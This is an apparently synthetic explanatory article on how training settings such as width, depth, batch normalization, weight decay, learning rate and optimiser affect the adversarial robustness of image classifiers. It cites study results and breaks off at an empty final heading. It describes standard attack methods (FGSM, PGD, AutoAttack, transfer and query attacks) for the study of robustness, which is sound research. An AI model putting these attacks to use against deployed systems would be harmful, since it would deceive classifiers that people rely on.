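# How width, depth, activation function, weight decay, learning rate and optimiser affect adversarial robustness

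## What is measured and which settings are varied

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give the right answer after someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Neural networks that classify images mostly lack this ability unless their designers train for it. A network can label 95% of ordinary test photographs correctly but get nearly all of them wrong after an attacker changes the pixels by amounts a person would hardly notice.

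Much of the research on this problem looks for special defences, but designers also make ordinary choices about a network's width, depth and activation function, the learning rate (the size of the training steps), the weight decay (how strongly training shrinks the weights) and the optimiser (the method that computes the steps). *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings behind 21 published defences for the same set of photographs. Learning rates ran from 0.01 to 0.3, weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005, and training from 30 to 300 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). If such settings affect robustness on their own, an improvement credited to a defence may come from its settings, and a designer may gain or lose robustness without meaning to.

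### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example for an input x with correct label y is a changed input x + δ that the model mislabels, where the size of the change δ is limited by ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The number ε is the perturbation budget, and it must be stated with a norm, the rule for measuring the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the input, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a common choice, an attacker can change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

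*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes are enough to fool a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight, the score shifts by ε·m·n, where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. Most studies in this area use CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 values. At ε = 8/255, an attacker can shift the score by about 96 times the average size of a weight without moving any value by more than about 3% of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It erred on 1.6% of ordinary images and on 99%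 of images attacked with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the choice of attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. The definition includes the attack because checking every allowed δ is rarely feasible for a large network, so researchers search for a δ that causes a misclassification and count the inputs on which the search fails. Because the search can miss adversarial examples, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack can leave it far too high.

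The simplest common attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL). Here L is the loss, the measure of error that training lowers, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + a·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

In this formula, θ stands for the model's weights, a is the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest point within the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports results for both attacks on one CIFAR-10 model with 87.3% clean accuracy. At a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps.

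These are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker has the model and can compute its gradients. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) distinguishes two main options for attackers without that access. In a transfer attack, they build a substitute model, attack it, and hope the result also fools the target. In a query attack, they send the target many inputs and work from its outputs. When Mądry and colleagues computed 7-step PGD on an ordinarily trained copy of their network and transferred the images, the target still got 86.0% right, compared with 45.8% under a white-box attack.

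PGD can also fail with full access to the model. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced such failures to PGD's fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. If a model's raw output scores are very large, the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to 0, so PGD has no direction to follow. When Croce and Hein divided the scores of one published CIFAR-10 model by constants of up to 1,000, which doesn't change its predictions, PGD became much more effective.

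Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and counts an input as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that shrink their step size when progress stalls, one of them using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. On 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. AutoAttack has since become the usual test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than a final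 one.

A weak attack can also distort comparisons between settings, which is the more serious concern here. Pang and colleagues tried a variant of adversarial training that stops the attack on the training images early. Its accuracy under 10-step PGD was almost the same as their default's (53.22% against 53.58%), and its clean accuracy was four points higher. Under AutoAttack, the variant was clearly worse, at 46.04% against 48.51%.

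### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on unaltered examples small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst allowed version of each example. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over examples. At ε = 0 the inner maximum disappears and standard training is left. In practice each training step has two parts. With the weights held fixed, PGD perturbs the current batch of images to raise the loss; then the optimiser updates the weights to lower the loss on those perturbed images. Ten PGD steps mean ten extra gradient computations per update, so the method is slow. It works, though. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network from standard training got 99.2% of clean images right and 6.4% under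 FGSM at ε = 0.3. Adversarial training of the same architecture gave 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack that Mądry and colleagues tried.

The standard training objective does not reward robustness, so a setting can affect robustness only as a side effect. In adversarial training, the setting also affects how well the network fits the attacked images and how well that fit carries over to new ones. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, tested networks from standard training at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, an eighth of the budget that Pang and colleagues used for adversarially trained ones. Because the budgets differ, the two sets of percentages should not be compared directly.

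### Width, depth, activation functions and batch normalization

Depth is the number of layers in a network. Width is the number of units in a layer or, in an image network, the number of channels, each of which detects one kind of pattern across the image. Many robustness studies use Wide ResNets, which *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) introduced. These networks have three groups of N residual blocks, which add their output to their input. WRN-d-k has d layers, and the layers in its three groups have 16k, 32k and 64k channels. The depth d is 6N + 4 (*The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, 2019). WRN-28-10 has four blocks per group and widths of 160, 320 and 640.

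The number of weights grows in proportion to depth but with the square of width. At 40 layers, Zagoruyko and Komodakis counted 0.6 million weights for k = 1, 2.2 million for k = 2, 8.9 million for k = 4 and 35.7 million for k = 8. Widening a network while holding everything else fixed therefore also adds many weights, and it is hard to tell whether the width or the number of weights caused the result. Comparing WRN-40-8 with WRN-28-10, which has 36.5 million weights, is closer to a test of shape alone.

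An activation function is the nonlinear function that a network applies to each unit's value z between layers. The ones that matter most here are these:

| Function | Formula | Value at z = −1 | Slope at z = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 | jumps |
| Leaky ReLU | z if z > 0, otherwise a small multiple such as 0.01z | −0.01 | jumps |
| SELU | 1.051z if z > 0, otherwise 1.758(eᶻ − 1) | −1.11 | jumps |
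| GELU | z·Φ(z), with Φ the normal distribution function | −0.16 | smooth |
| Softplus | log(1 + eᶻ) | 0.31 | smooth |

The last column is relevant because gradient attacks, and adversarial training that uses them, rely on the slope of the loss at one input to predict the loss at a nearby one. A jump in slope makes that prediction less accurate.

During training, batch normalization subtracts each channel's mean over the current batch, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time it uses running averages instead of the batch's mean and standard deviation. Benz and colleagues studied it alongside width, depth, variants of ReLU, weight decay, initial learning rate and optimiser.

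### How the optimiser changes the weights

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each update from a random batch of B training examples. With momentum and weight decay, Zimmer and Karame write it as:

gₜ = (1/B) Σ ∇L(θₜ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + λθₜ

vₜ = μvₜ₋₁ + gₜ

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηvₜ

The gradient here is with respect to the weights. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, the momentum μ (commonly 0.9) carries over part of the previous steps, and the weight decay λ pulls every weight towards zero. The *SGD* optimiser in PyTorch, a widely used software library, also adds λθ to the gradient before applying momentum.

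Without momentum, the three lines reduce to θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)θₜ − η∇L. Pang and colleagues use default values of η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005. If the loss gradient were zero, each step would multiply the weights by 0.99995, shrinking them by about 2% over the 391 steps of a CIFAR-10 epoch at batch size 128. The shrinkage depends on the product ηλ, so an experiment that changes only the learning rate, cutting it tenfold, also cuts the shrinkage per step tenfold.

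Adam, the main alternative to SGD, gives each weight its own step size. It keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average s of the squared gradient, and moves each weight by roughly η·m/√s. Suppose two weights have the same value, but the gradients of one are typically 100 times as large as those of the other. If the weight decay term λθ is part of the gradient, Adam divides it by √s too, and the weight with large gradients shrinks about 100 times more slowly. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) proposed AdamW, which leaves λθ out of both running averages and subtracts it from the weights directly, so that both weights shrink at the same rate. The same λ therefore has different effects in SGD, Adam and AdamW. Loshchilov and Hutter supported the change with results on clean test error, which leave its effect on robustness open.

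### A classifier with two weights

Weight decay does not necessarily make a model more robust, even if it shrinks the weights and so makes the output less sensitive to the input. A linear classifier with two weights is enough to show this.

Suppose the input x = (0.5, 0.3) has the label +1, and a linear classifier with weights w predicts +1 whenever w·x is positive. The worst ℓ∞ change of size ε lowers w·x by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) derives this for any number of weights. If w·x is positive, the prediction therefore stays correct under any change smaller than (w·x)/‖w‖₁.

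For w = (2, 0) the score is 1.0 and ‖w‖₁ is 2, so the limit is 0.5. For w = (1, 1) the score is 0.8 and ‖w‖₁ is again 2, so the limit is 0.4. An attacker with a budget of 0.45 can move x from (0.5, 0.3) to (0.05, −0.15). At that point w = (2, 0) still classifies x correctly, with a score of 0.1, but w = (1, 1) misclassifies it, with a score of −0.1. Halving the weights to (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) also halves the scores and norms, so the limits remain 0.5 and 0.4. The limit depends on the direction of w, so smaller weights alone do not give robustness.

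The best weight direction depends on the attacker's norm. Under ℓ2 changes the limit is (w·x)/‖w‖₂, which is 0.5 for (2, 0) and about 0.57 for (1, 1), so the ranking reverses. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule for linear classifiers. Among those that score every training example at least 1 on the correct side, the most robust is the one whose weights have the smallest dual norm, which is ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks and ℓ2 for ℓ2 attacks. Small weights therefore help only when the minimum score is fixed.

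Weight decay can still affect robustness, because training balances it against the loss, which changes the direction of the final weights. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) compares two forms of weight decay in linear classifiers that distinguish 3s from 7s. Clean error was about 4% with either an ℓ1 or an ℓ2 penalty. Under FGSM, an ℓ∞ attack, the error was 43% with the ℓ1 penalty and 64% with the ℓ2 penalty.

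Scaling up the weights can make an attack fail without changing the real limit. With w = (2000, 0), the limit is still 0.5, but the score at x is 1,000, so the gradient of the usual logistic loss contains a factor of about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. PGD starting from x would not move, and the classifier would wrongly appear robust even at a budget of 0.6.

### Three meanings of "early" and "late"

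Studies of when a setting has its effect define "early" and "late" differently. Benz and colleagues compare the first epochs of standard training with the last. Studies of adversarial training tend to divide the run at the first learning-rate drop, because robust overfitting (test robust accuracy falls while training robust accuracy keeps rising) typically begins after it. In Pang and colleagues' default run of 110 epochs, the learning rate drops tenfold at epochs 100 and 105, so epoch 95 is late by epoch count but early by the learning-rate schedule.

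Delayed robustness is a rise in robust accuracy long after clean test accuracy has levelled off. Studies of it compare the period before clean accuracy levels off with the period long after. An ordinary run of 100 or 200 epochs may end before that later period begins.

A model's reported robustness also depends on when in training the tested checkpoint, or copy of the model, was saved. Pang and colleagues report results for the checkpoint with the best accuracy under 10-step PGD, whereas other studies report results for the last one. If robust accuracy peaks high and then declines under one setting but holds steady under another, the two settings can rank in opposite orders depending on which checkpoint is used.

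## Standard training tracked epoch by epoch

Measuring a network repeatedly as it trains shows when a setting has its effect, which a single test of the finished network cannot do. Benz and colleagues did this for standard training. They varied width, depth, the type of ReLU, weight decay, initial learning rate and optimiser one at a time, and plotted clean accuracy and a measure of robustness over the epochs. Most settings made little difference to the robustness measure, but high values of weight decay and initial learning rate raised it early in training and lowered it by the end.

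### Local input gradient similarity

A network can misclassify an attacked image because the attack worked, or because it would have misclassified the unaltered image anyway. Both errors lower robust accuracy, so robust accuracy can rise during training just because the network is learning to classify unaltered images.

Benz and colleagues wanted to separate the two causes. They call a model useful if its output agrees with the correct labels, which clean accuracy measures, and robustly useful if the agreement survives an attack, which robust accuracy measures. For robustness on its own they use local input gradient similarity (LIGS), which does not count correct answers at all:

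LIGS = E[ ∇L(x, y) · ∇L(x + ν, y) / ( ‖∇L(x, y)‖ ‖∇L(x + ν, y)‖ ) ]

Here ∇L(x, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ν is a small perturbation, and E is the average over images and perturbations. The expression in the brackets is the cosine of the angle between the gradients at an image and at its perturbed copy. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

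By default, ν is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 for each colour value, or about 2.5 of the usual 255 steps if colour values run from 0 to 1. The noise has a typical ℓ2 length of 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.55, over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. This is roughly twice the ℓ2 budget of 0.25 for attacks in the same study, but the noise has a random direction rather than one chosen by an attacker.

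Some evidence suggests that LIGS tracks robustness. When Benz and colleagues added a loss term that raised LIGS, robust accuracy rose by a large margin and clean accuracy changed little. Adversarial training, which produces much higher robust accuracy than standard training, kept LIGS close to 1 throughout. In standard training, LIGS started high and fell as the network learned. It also fell when they replaced the Gaussian noise with uniform noise, an FGSM perturbation or a PGD perturbation, each of size 0.01.

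But a high LIGS does not guarantee robustness. For a linear classifier with two classes and the logistic loss, the input gradient is a multiple of the weight vector w, and its sign depends only on the label. LIGS is therefore exactly 1, whatever the weights are. This holds even for Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier for 3s and 7s, which erred on 99% of attacked images. LIGS is a cosine, so it does not depend on the gradient's length, which determines how fast the loss rises as the attacker changes the image. It seems safer to read LIGS as a measure of how steady the gradient's direction is near an image, and to treat a difference in LIGS as a hint that needs checking with an attack.

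### Batch normalization as a yardstick

Batch normalization has a large effect, which makes it a useful comparison for judging whether another setting's effect is small. Benz and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet networks with and without it and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Unlike VGG networks, ResNets have residual blocks with shortcut connections around their layers. The number in each network's name is its number of layers. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

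| Data and network | Clean accuracy without / with batch normalization | Robust accuracy without / with batch normalization |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 90.06% / 92.48% | 51.30% / 39.31% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 91.89% / 93.70% | 34.01% / 28.61% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 92.15% / 95.60% | 29.24% / 9.15% |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 95.76% / 96.43% | 62.24% / 52.90% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 71.60% / 76.54% | 28.00% / 19.50% |

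The VGG networks trained for 300 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.01, which dropped tenfold at epoch 200. The CIFAR-10 ResNet50 trained for 350 epochs with an initial rate of 0.1, which dropped at epochs 150 and 250.

The 20-point loss for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 is the largest in the table, but part of it probably comes from a weakness in the attack. Benz and colleagues also ran PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares the model's raw scores for the correct class and its nearest rival. With the same budget and number of steps, robust accuracy was 17.09% without batch normalization and 8.72% with it, a gap of about 8 points. The ordinary PGD attack had therefore missed many adversarial examples for the network without batch normalization. For VGG11 on CIFAR-10, the two attacks give results within half a point of each other, so its 12-point loss is a more reliable measure of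 the effect of batch normalization.

A weak attack can even reverse the result. Benz and colleagues found that VGG16 on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 51.28% with batch normalization and 23.26% without it under single-step FGSM at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Under 20-step PGD at 1/255, its accuracy was 56.05% with batch normalization and 63.18% without it. We would expect this from LIGS, because batch normalization makes the gradient at the starting image a poorer guide to the loss nearby, which weakens FGSM more than PGD.

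Higher clean accuracy does not seem to explain the loss of robustness, since layer normalization lowered both accuracies of the CIFAR-10 ResNet50, clean accuracy to 90.37% and robust accuracy to 7.24%. Layer normalization rescales activations with statistics from a single image rather than a batch. Group and instance normalization also cut the model's robust accuracy to around 10% or less.

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues had reported the same effect with repeated runs in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019). They trained an eight-layer VGG network on SVHN from five random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. Accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD was 27.1% (standard error 0.3 points) without batch normalization and 10% (standard error 1 point) with it. They attribute the drop partly to batch normalization giving every channel the same mean and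 variance over the batch, which removes some of the differences in distance between inputs that later layers could use to tell clear examples from ambiguous ones.

Benz and colleagues found that batch normalization lowered LIGS throughout standard training of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. In adversarial training, it made almost no difference to LIGS or robust accuracy.

### The six settings

For the six other settings, Benz and colleagues report LIGS and clean accuracy but describe most of the differences in words, such as "slightly" or "by a small margin". They single out only one value, an initial learning rate of 0.5, which is 50 times the rate they used for the VGG networks and five times the rate for ResNet50.

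Wider networks had slightly higher LIGS and deeper ones slightly lower. Leaky ReLU was indistinguishable from ReLU. SELU gave slightly higher LIGS but lower clean accuracy. Because LIGS falls as a network learns, SELU's may be higher only because the network learned less.

SGD and AdaGrad, an optimiser that shrinks each weight's steps as its squared gradients add up, gave similar LIGS. Adam's was slightly higher, although in other tests Adam has produced networks less robust under attack. The optimiser affected clean accuracy more than LIGS.

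High weight decay and an initial learning rate of 0.5 each raised LIGS in the early epochs and lowered it by the end, though weight decay lowered it only slightly. In both cases, clean accuracy was lower early and higher at the end, so the network with higher clean accuracy had lower LIGS at each stage.

These settings may change how fast the network learns and how far it gets without changing the trade-off between accuracy and LIGS. Large steps and strong weight decay can slow the early fit. If so, the network would have lower accuracy and higher LIGS than the other network at epoch 10, but would move further along the same trade-off by the end of training. Comparing the networks at equal clean accuracy instead of at equal epochs would test this. If the difference in LIGS then disappeared, a designer could not use high weight decay to get a more robust network at the same accuracy.

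The initial learning rate affects every later step too, because the schedules in the study divide the current rate by ten at each drop. Runs that start at 0.5 and 0.01 therefore continue at 0.05 and 0.001 after the first drop. Learning rate and weight decay are not independent, since their product sets how fast the weights shrink. With batch normalization, both also alter the effective learning rate, which is the size of a step relative to the size of the weights.

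The effect of shortcut connections also depends on the stage of training. When Benz and colleagues removed them from a 20-layer ResNet, LIGS hardly changed. Removing them from a 56-layer ResNet had a large effect early in training, but little of it remained by the end.

It is unclear how many of the small differences would appear again in a second run. Benz and colleagues mention repeating a run with other seeds only for a separate experiment on non-robust features. Galloway and colleagues report a standard error of 1 point over five SVHN runs, which implies that single runs typically differed from their average by about 2 points of robust accuracy. That figure does not apply to LIGS, but it is a reason not to rank two settings by a slight difference between their curves. Benz and colleagues conclude that only normalization has a significant and consistent influence on LIGS.

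That conclusion does not rule out larger effects on robust accuracy. Galloway and colleagues trained VGG networks of several depths on CIFAR-10 for up to 350 epochs. They attacked the networks with 20 steps of ℓ∞ PGD at a budget of 0.03, on images rescaled to zero mean and unit variance. The initial learning rate was 0.1 with batch normalization and lower without it.

| Layers | Robust accuracy without batch normalization | Robust accuracy with batch normalization |
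|---|---|---|
| 8 | 55.6% | 40.6% |
| 11 | 53.7% | 43.8% |
| 13 | 40.3% | 28.5% |
| 16 | – | 28.9% |
| 19 | – | 30.0% |

The standard errors are all below 1 point. Going from 8 to 13 layers lowered robustness by 12 to 15 points, about as much as adding batch normalization did, and raised clean accuracy by only about 2.5 points. Going from 13 to 19 layers did not lower robustness further. Galloway and colleagues found that robustness rose with depth in fully connected networks on MNIST without batch normalization. A small effect of depth on LIGS in one set of networks is therefore weak evidence of how robust a deeper network of another design will be.

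### Which features the network learns first

Benz and colleagues explain the fall in LIGS by the kinds of pattern the network relies on. They build on a distinction that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues drew in 2019. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed change to each input:

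E[ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust. The outline of a ship might be robust, while a faint texture common in photographs of ships might not be. If a network learns robust features first and non-robust ones later, its gradients should become less stable as training goes on, which would explain the falling LIGS.

Ordinary photographs cannot answer this question, because their robust and non-robust features point to the same label. Benz and colleagues built a dataset in which the two conflict. They started from images that contain mainly robust features, each made by altering an unrelated photograph until an adversarially trained network responds to it as it would to a chosen original. They then used a standard network to add non-robust features of the next class in the list. Deer follows cat in CIFAR-10's usual order, so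 an image with the robust features of a cat would carry the non-robust features of a deer.

If every such image is labelled "deer", a network can fit the labels by learning to associate "deer" with either cat-like robust features or deer-like non-robust features. For an ordinary photograph of a cat, the first rule predicts "deer" and the second predicts "cat". Counting the predictions that match each rule shows which features the network is using.

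A ResNet18 was trained for 150 epochs with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epochs 50 and 100. With batch normalization, accuracy on the robust features peaked at around 80% within the first few epochs and then fell sharply, while accuracy on the non-robust features rose slowly and eventually overtook it. Without batch normalization, the network used the robust features throughout and ignored the non-robust ones.

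Another of their experiments helps explain the role of batch normalization. On a dataset where only non-robust features predict the label, a ResNet18 without batch normalization never exceeded 10% accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes. With batch normalization, accuracy also stayed at that level for about 25 epochs while LIGS rose, and LIGS then plunged once accuracy began to improve. Benz and colleagues repeated this experiment with different seeds and found the same pattern each time. It also shows that LIGS is a very different measure from robust accuracy, since LIGS rose while the network's accuracy was still at chance.

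The dataset with conflicting features gives the clearest evidence that networks learn robust features first, but the conflict is artificial. In ordinary photographs, a ship's outline and texture both help predict the label, so a network doesn't need to drop the outline to use the texture. The sharp fall after the peak may therefore exaggerate what a network loses in normal training.

### Evidence against a switch between features

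In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) used transfer attacks to test whether networks shift from robust to non-robust features as they train. Adversarial examples made on a partly trained network often fool other networks better than examples made on the fully trained version. A common explanation was that the partly trained network relies more on robust features, which other networks share. They reasoned that if this shift occurs, examples made early in training should work best against targets that use robust features, and examples made late in training should work best against targets that use non-robust features.

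They trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, attacked it at each epoch, and tested the resulting images on four target networks, one trained on robust features and three on non-robust ones. The same stage of training produced the most successful attacks on all four. In a second test, they trained the attacked network on either robust or non-robust features and tested the resulting images on ten ordinary networks. In both cases, success peaked around epochs 50 and 100 and then declined. Each curve averages three training runs.

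The second test is less convincing than the first because, as Benz and colleagues point out, the method used to make its non-robust dataset leaves some robust features in. Two of the three non-robust targets in the first test avoid this problem, since only non-robust features predict the label in their training data.

The peak came after a cut in the learning rate. Gubri and colleagues cut the rate tenfold at epochs 50 and 100 of a 150-epoch run, and the best epoch for each of the ten targets was between 51 and 55. When they instead made a single cut at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125, a peak appeared after the cut each time, though it was smaller when the cut was at epoch 25. There was no peak when the learning rate was constant.

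This conflicts less with the result on conflicting features than it may seem to. Benz and colleagues saw accuracy on robust features peak in the first few epochs, long before any learning-rate drop. Gubri and colleagues mostly compare the epochs just after a drop with the end of the run, and they infer which features a network uses from how well attacks transfer. A network could learn robust features first and still change in some other way after a drop. The transfer results still make it doubtful that growing reliance on non-robust features explains everything that happens late in training. They are also a reason for caution in reading the curves for weight decay and initial learning rate, because a change that seems to depend on the number of epochs may come from the learning-rate schedule.

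### Image corruptions

Robustness to image corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and low contrast can also appear early in training and then fade. A corruption can change an image far more than an attack does, but it isn't chosen to fool a particular network. Tests of corruption robustness measure average accuracy under fixed types of corruption, usually at five levels of severity, without searching for the worst case.

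Robustness to noise and robustness to other corruptions can move in opposite directions. Galloway and colleagues found that batch normalization lowered accuracy under every type and level of noise they tried on CIFAR-10. In WRN-28-10, however, it raised accuracy by 4.9 points under contrast changes and by 2.8 points under snow. Benz and colleagues found that adversarial training helped VGG16 against noise but hurt it against fog and contrast changes. Noise is the corruption most like an attack, because both add fine detail unrelated to the object.

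Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, tracked corruption robustness in each layer of a ResNet-18 during training by measuring how similar its activations were for clean and corrupted versions of the same images. In the layers nearest the input, the similarity was highest early in training and then declined, more steeply for more severe corruptions. In the deeper layers, it rose and fell without a clear trend.

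In one experiment, they then took the shallow layers from an early, middle or late epoch, froze them, and retrained the rest of the network. The loss changed more gently as they perturbed the input when the frozen layers came from an early epoch. They also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs and tested it on ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of the test set. Accuracy was 39.2% with ordinary training, 42.5% when they froze the shallow layers early, and 43.1% when they reset those layers partway through to an earlier state and then trained them at a much lower learning rate. On a smaller version of ImageNet, average corruption error improved by between less than 1 point and 11.5 points, depending on the architecture. The interventions often lowered accuracy on clean images. In a ResNet-50 that already used AutoAugment, which alters the training images, both lowered it from 76.4% to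 74.3%.

These interventions are stronger evidence than a falling curve, because Yang and colleagues changed the layers and saw the finished network improve. But they did not run adversarial attacks, so the results do not show that freezing early layers would raise robust accuracy.

Yang and colleagues tried freezing the shallow layers at every stage from epoch 0 to epoch 40 and found that the benefit shrank slightly the later they did it. Freezing at epoch 0 leaves these layers with their random starting weights, but the network still did better on corrupted images than one with ordinary training. The benefit therefore does not seem to depend on robust features emerging during the first epochs. It may come more from the shallow layers never learning to pick up fine detail than from anything they learn early on.

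## Standard training: finished models compared

Benz and colleagues judged learning rate, weight decay and optimiser by LIGS, which is only weak evidence of robustness. Other researchers have attacked finished networks that differ in one of these settings. Some effects are large, but the same change can make a network more robust to one kind of attack and less to another.

### Learning rate

Zimmer and Karame trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with SGD and varied one setting at a time. Their defaults were a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005, momentum of 0.9 and batch size of 128. They trained for up to 200 epochs with early stopping and a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly towards zero. Each result is the average of three runs.

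They attacked 1,000 test images in two ways, both with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The transfer attack searches for a perturbation that gives ten substitute models a high loss together, even when the perturbation shifts slightly. The query attack is Square Attack, limited to 500 queries per image. The table gives the robust accuracy of a single network under each attack.

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer attack | Robust accuracy, query attack |
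|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.004 | 92% | 5% | 21% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |

Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised robust accuracy under the transfer attack from 0% to 48% but halved robust accuracy under the query attack. Almost all of the gain came at learning rates below 0.004, where clean accuracy also fell. At learning rates of 0.01 and above, the transfer attack fooled the network on almost every image.

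Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the loss under the query attack. At a learning rate of 0.1, about 27% of the images that the network classified correctly survived the attack, compared with 16% at 0.0001. The gain under the transfer attack may be slightly overstated, because Zimmer and Karame's formula for robust accuracy compares the prediction after the attack with the prediction before it, not with the label. If they applied it literally, the 48% may include images that the network misclassified before the attack.

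They repeated the test on ImageNet, training for 90 epochs with a learning rate that drops in steps. Starting the learning rate at 0.001 instead of 0.1 raised robust accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20% and lowered it under the query attack from 34% to 12%. Both changes are in the same direction as on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy fell from 69% to 47%, a large loss for a nine-point gain under the transfer attack.

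Zimmer and Karame's headline figure, a gain of up to 64 points against transfer attacks, comes from an ensemble of three networks. They trained each network on a separate part of CIFAR-10 and averaged the outputs.

### Weight decay, momentum and batch size

Zimmer and Karame conclude that lower weight decay helps against transfer attacks and higher weight decay helps against query attacks. For a single network, the results are less regular than that:

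| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, transfer attack | Robust accuracy, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 88% | 16% | 27% |
| 0.000004 | 87% | 41% | 26% |
| 0.00001 | 88% | 18% | 25% |
| 0.0001 | 94% | 1% | 32% |
| 0.0005 | 95% | 0% | 28% |
| 0.002 | 93% | 0% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 79% | 11% | 16% |

Robust accuracy under the transfer attack peaks at a weight decay of 0.000004, falls to zero, and rises again at the highest values, where the network is much less accurate. Under the query attack, it shows no clear trend until the highest values, where it drops. Zimmer and Karame describe robust accuracy rising with weight decay, which is easier to see in their ensembles trained on separate data.

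Varying momentum between 0.8 and 0.95 made almost no difference. At 0.99, clean accuracy fell to 84% and robust accuracy under the query attack to 17%. This fits the learning-rate results, because momentum μ multiplies the total effect of a steady gradient by about 1/(1 − μ). That factor rises from 5 at 0.8 to 20 at 0.95, which is like quadrupling the learning rate, and reaches 100 at 0.99.

Larger batches helped against the transfer attack, but only at the top of the range. Robust accuracy was 0% up to a batch size of 256, 12% at 1,024 and 27% at 2,048. Under the query attack, robust accuracy was between 32% and 36% for batch sizes from 32 to 1,024, then fell to 28% at 2,048.

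Many of these differences are too small to interpret. The default settings appear in all four series of runs, and their robust accuracy under the query attack was 26%, 28%, 29% and 34%. Randomly sampling 1,000 test images would give a standard error of only about 1.4 points, so the training runs probably varied too. A drop from 26% to 13% is well beyond this 8-point spread, but the difference between 26% at a learning rate of 0.1 and 22% at 0.01 is within it.

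### From the learning rate to input smoothness

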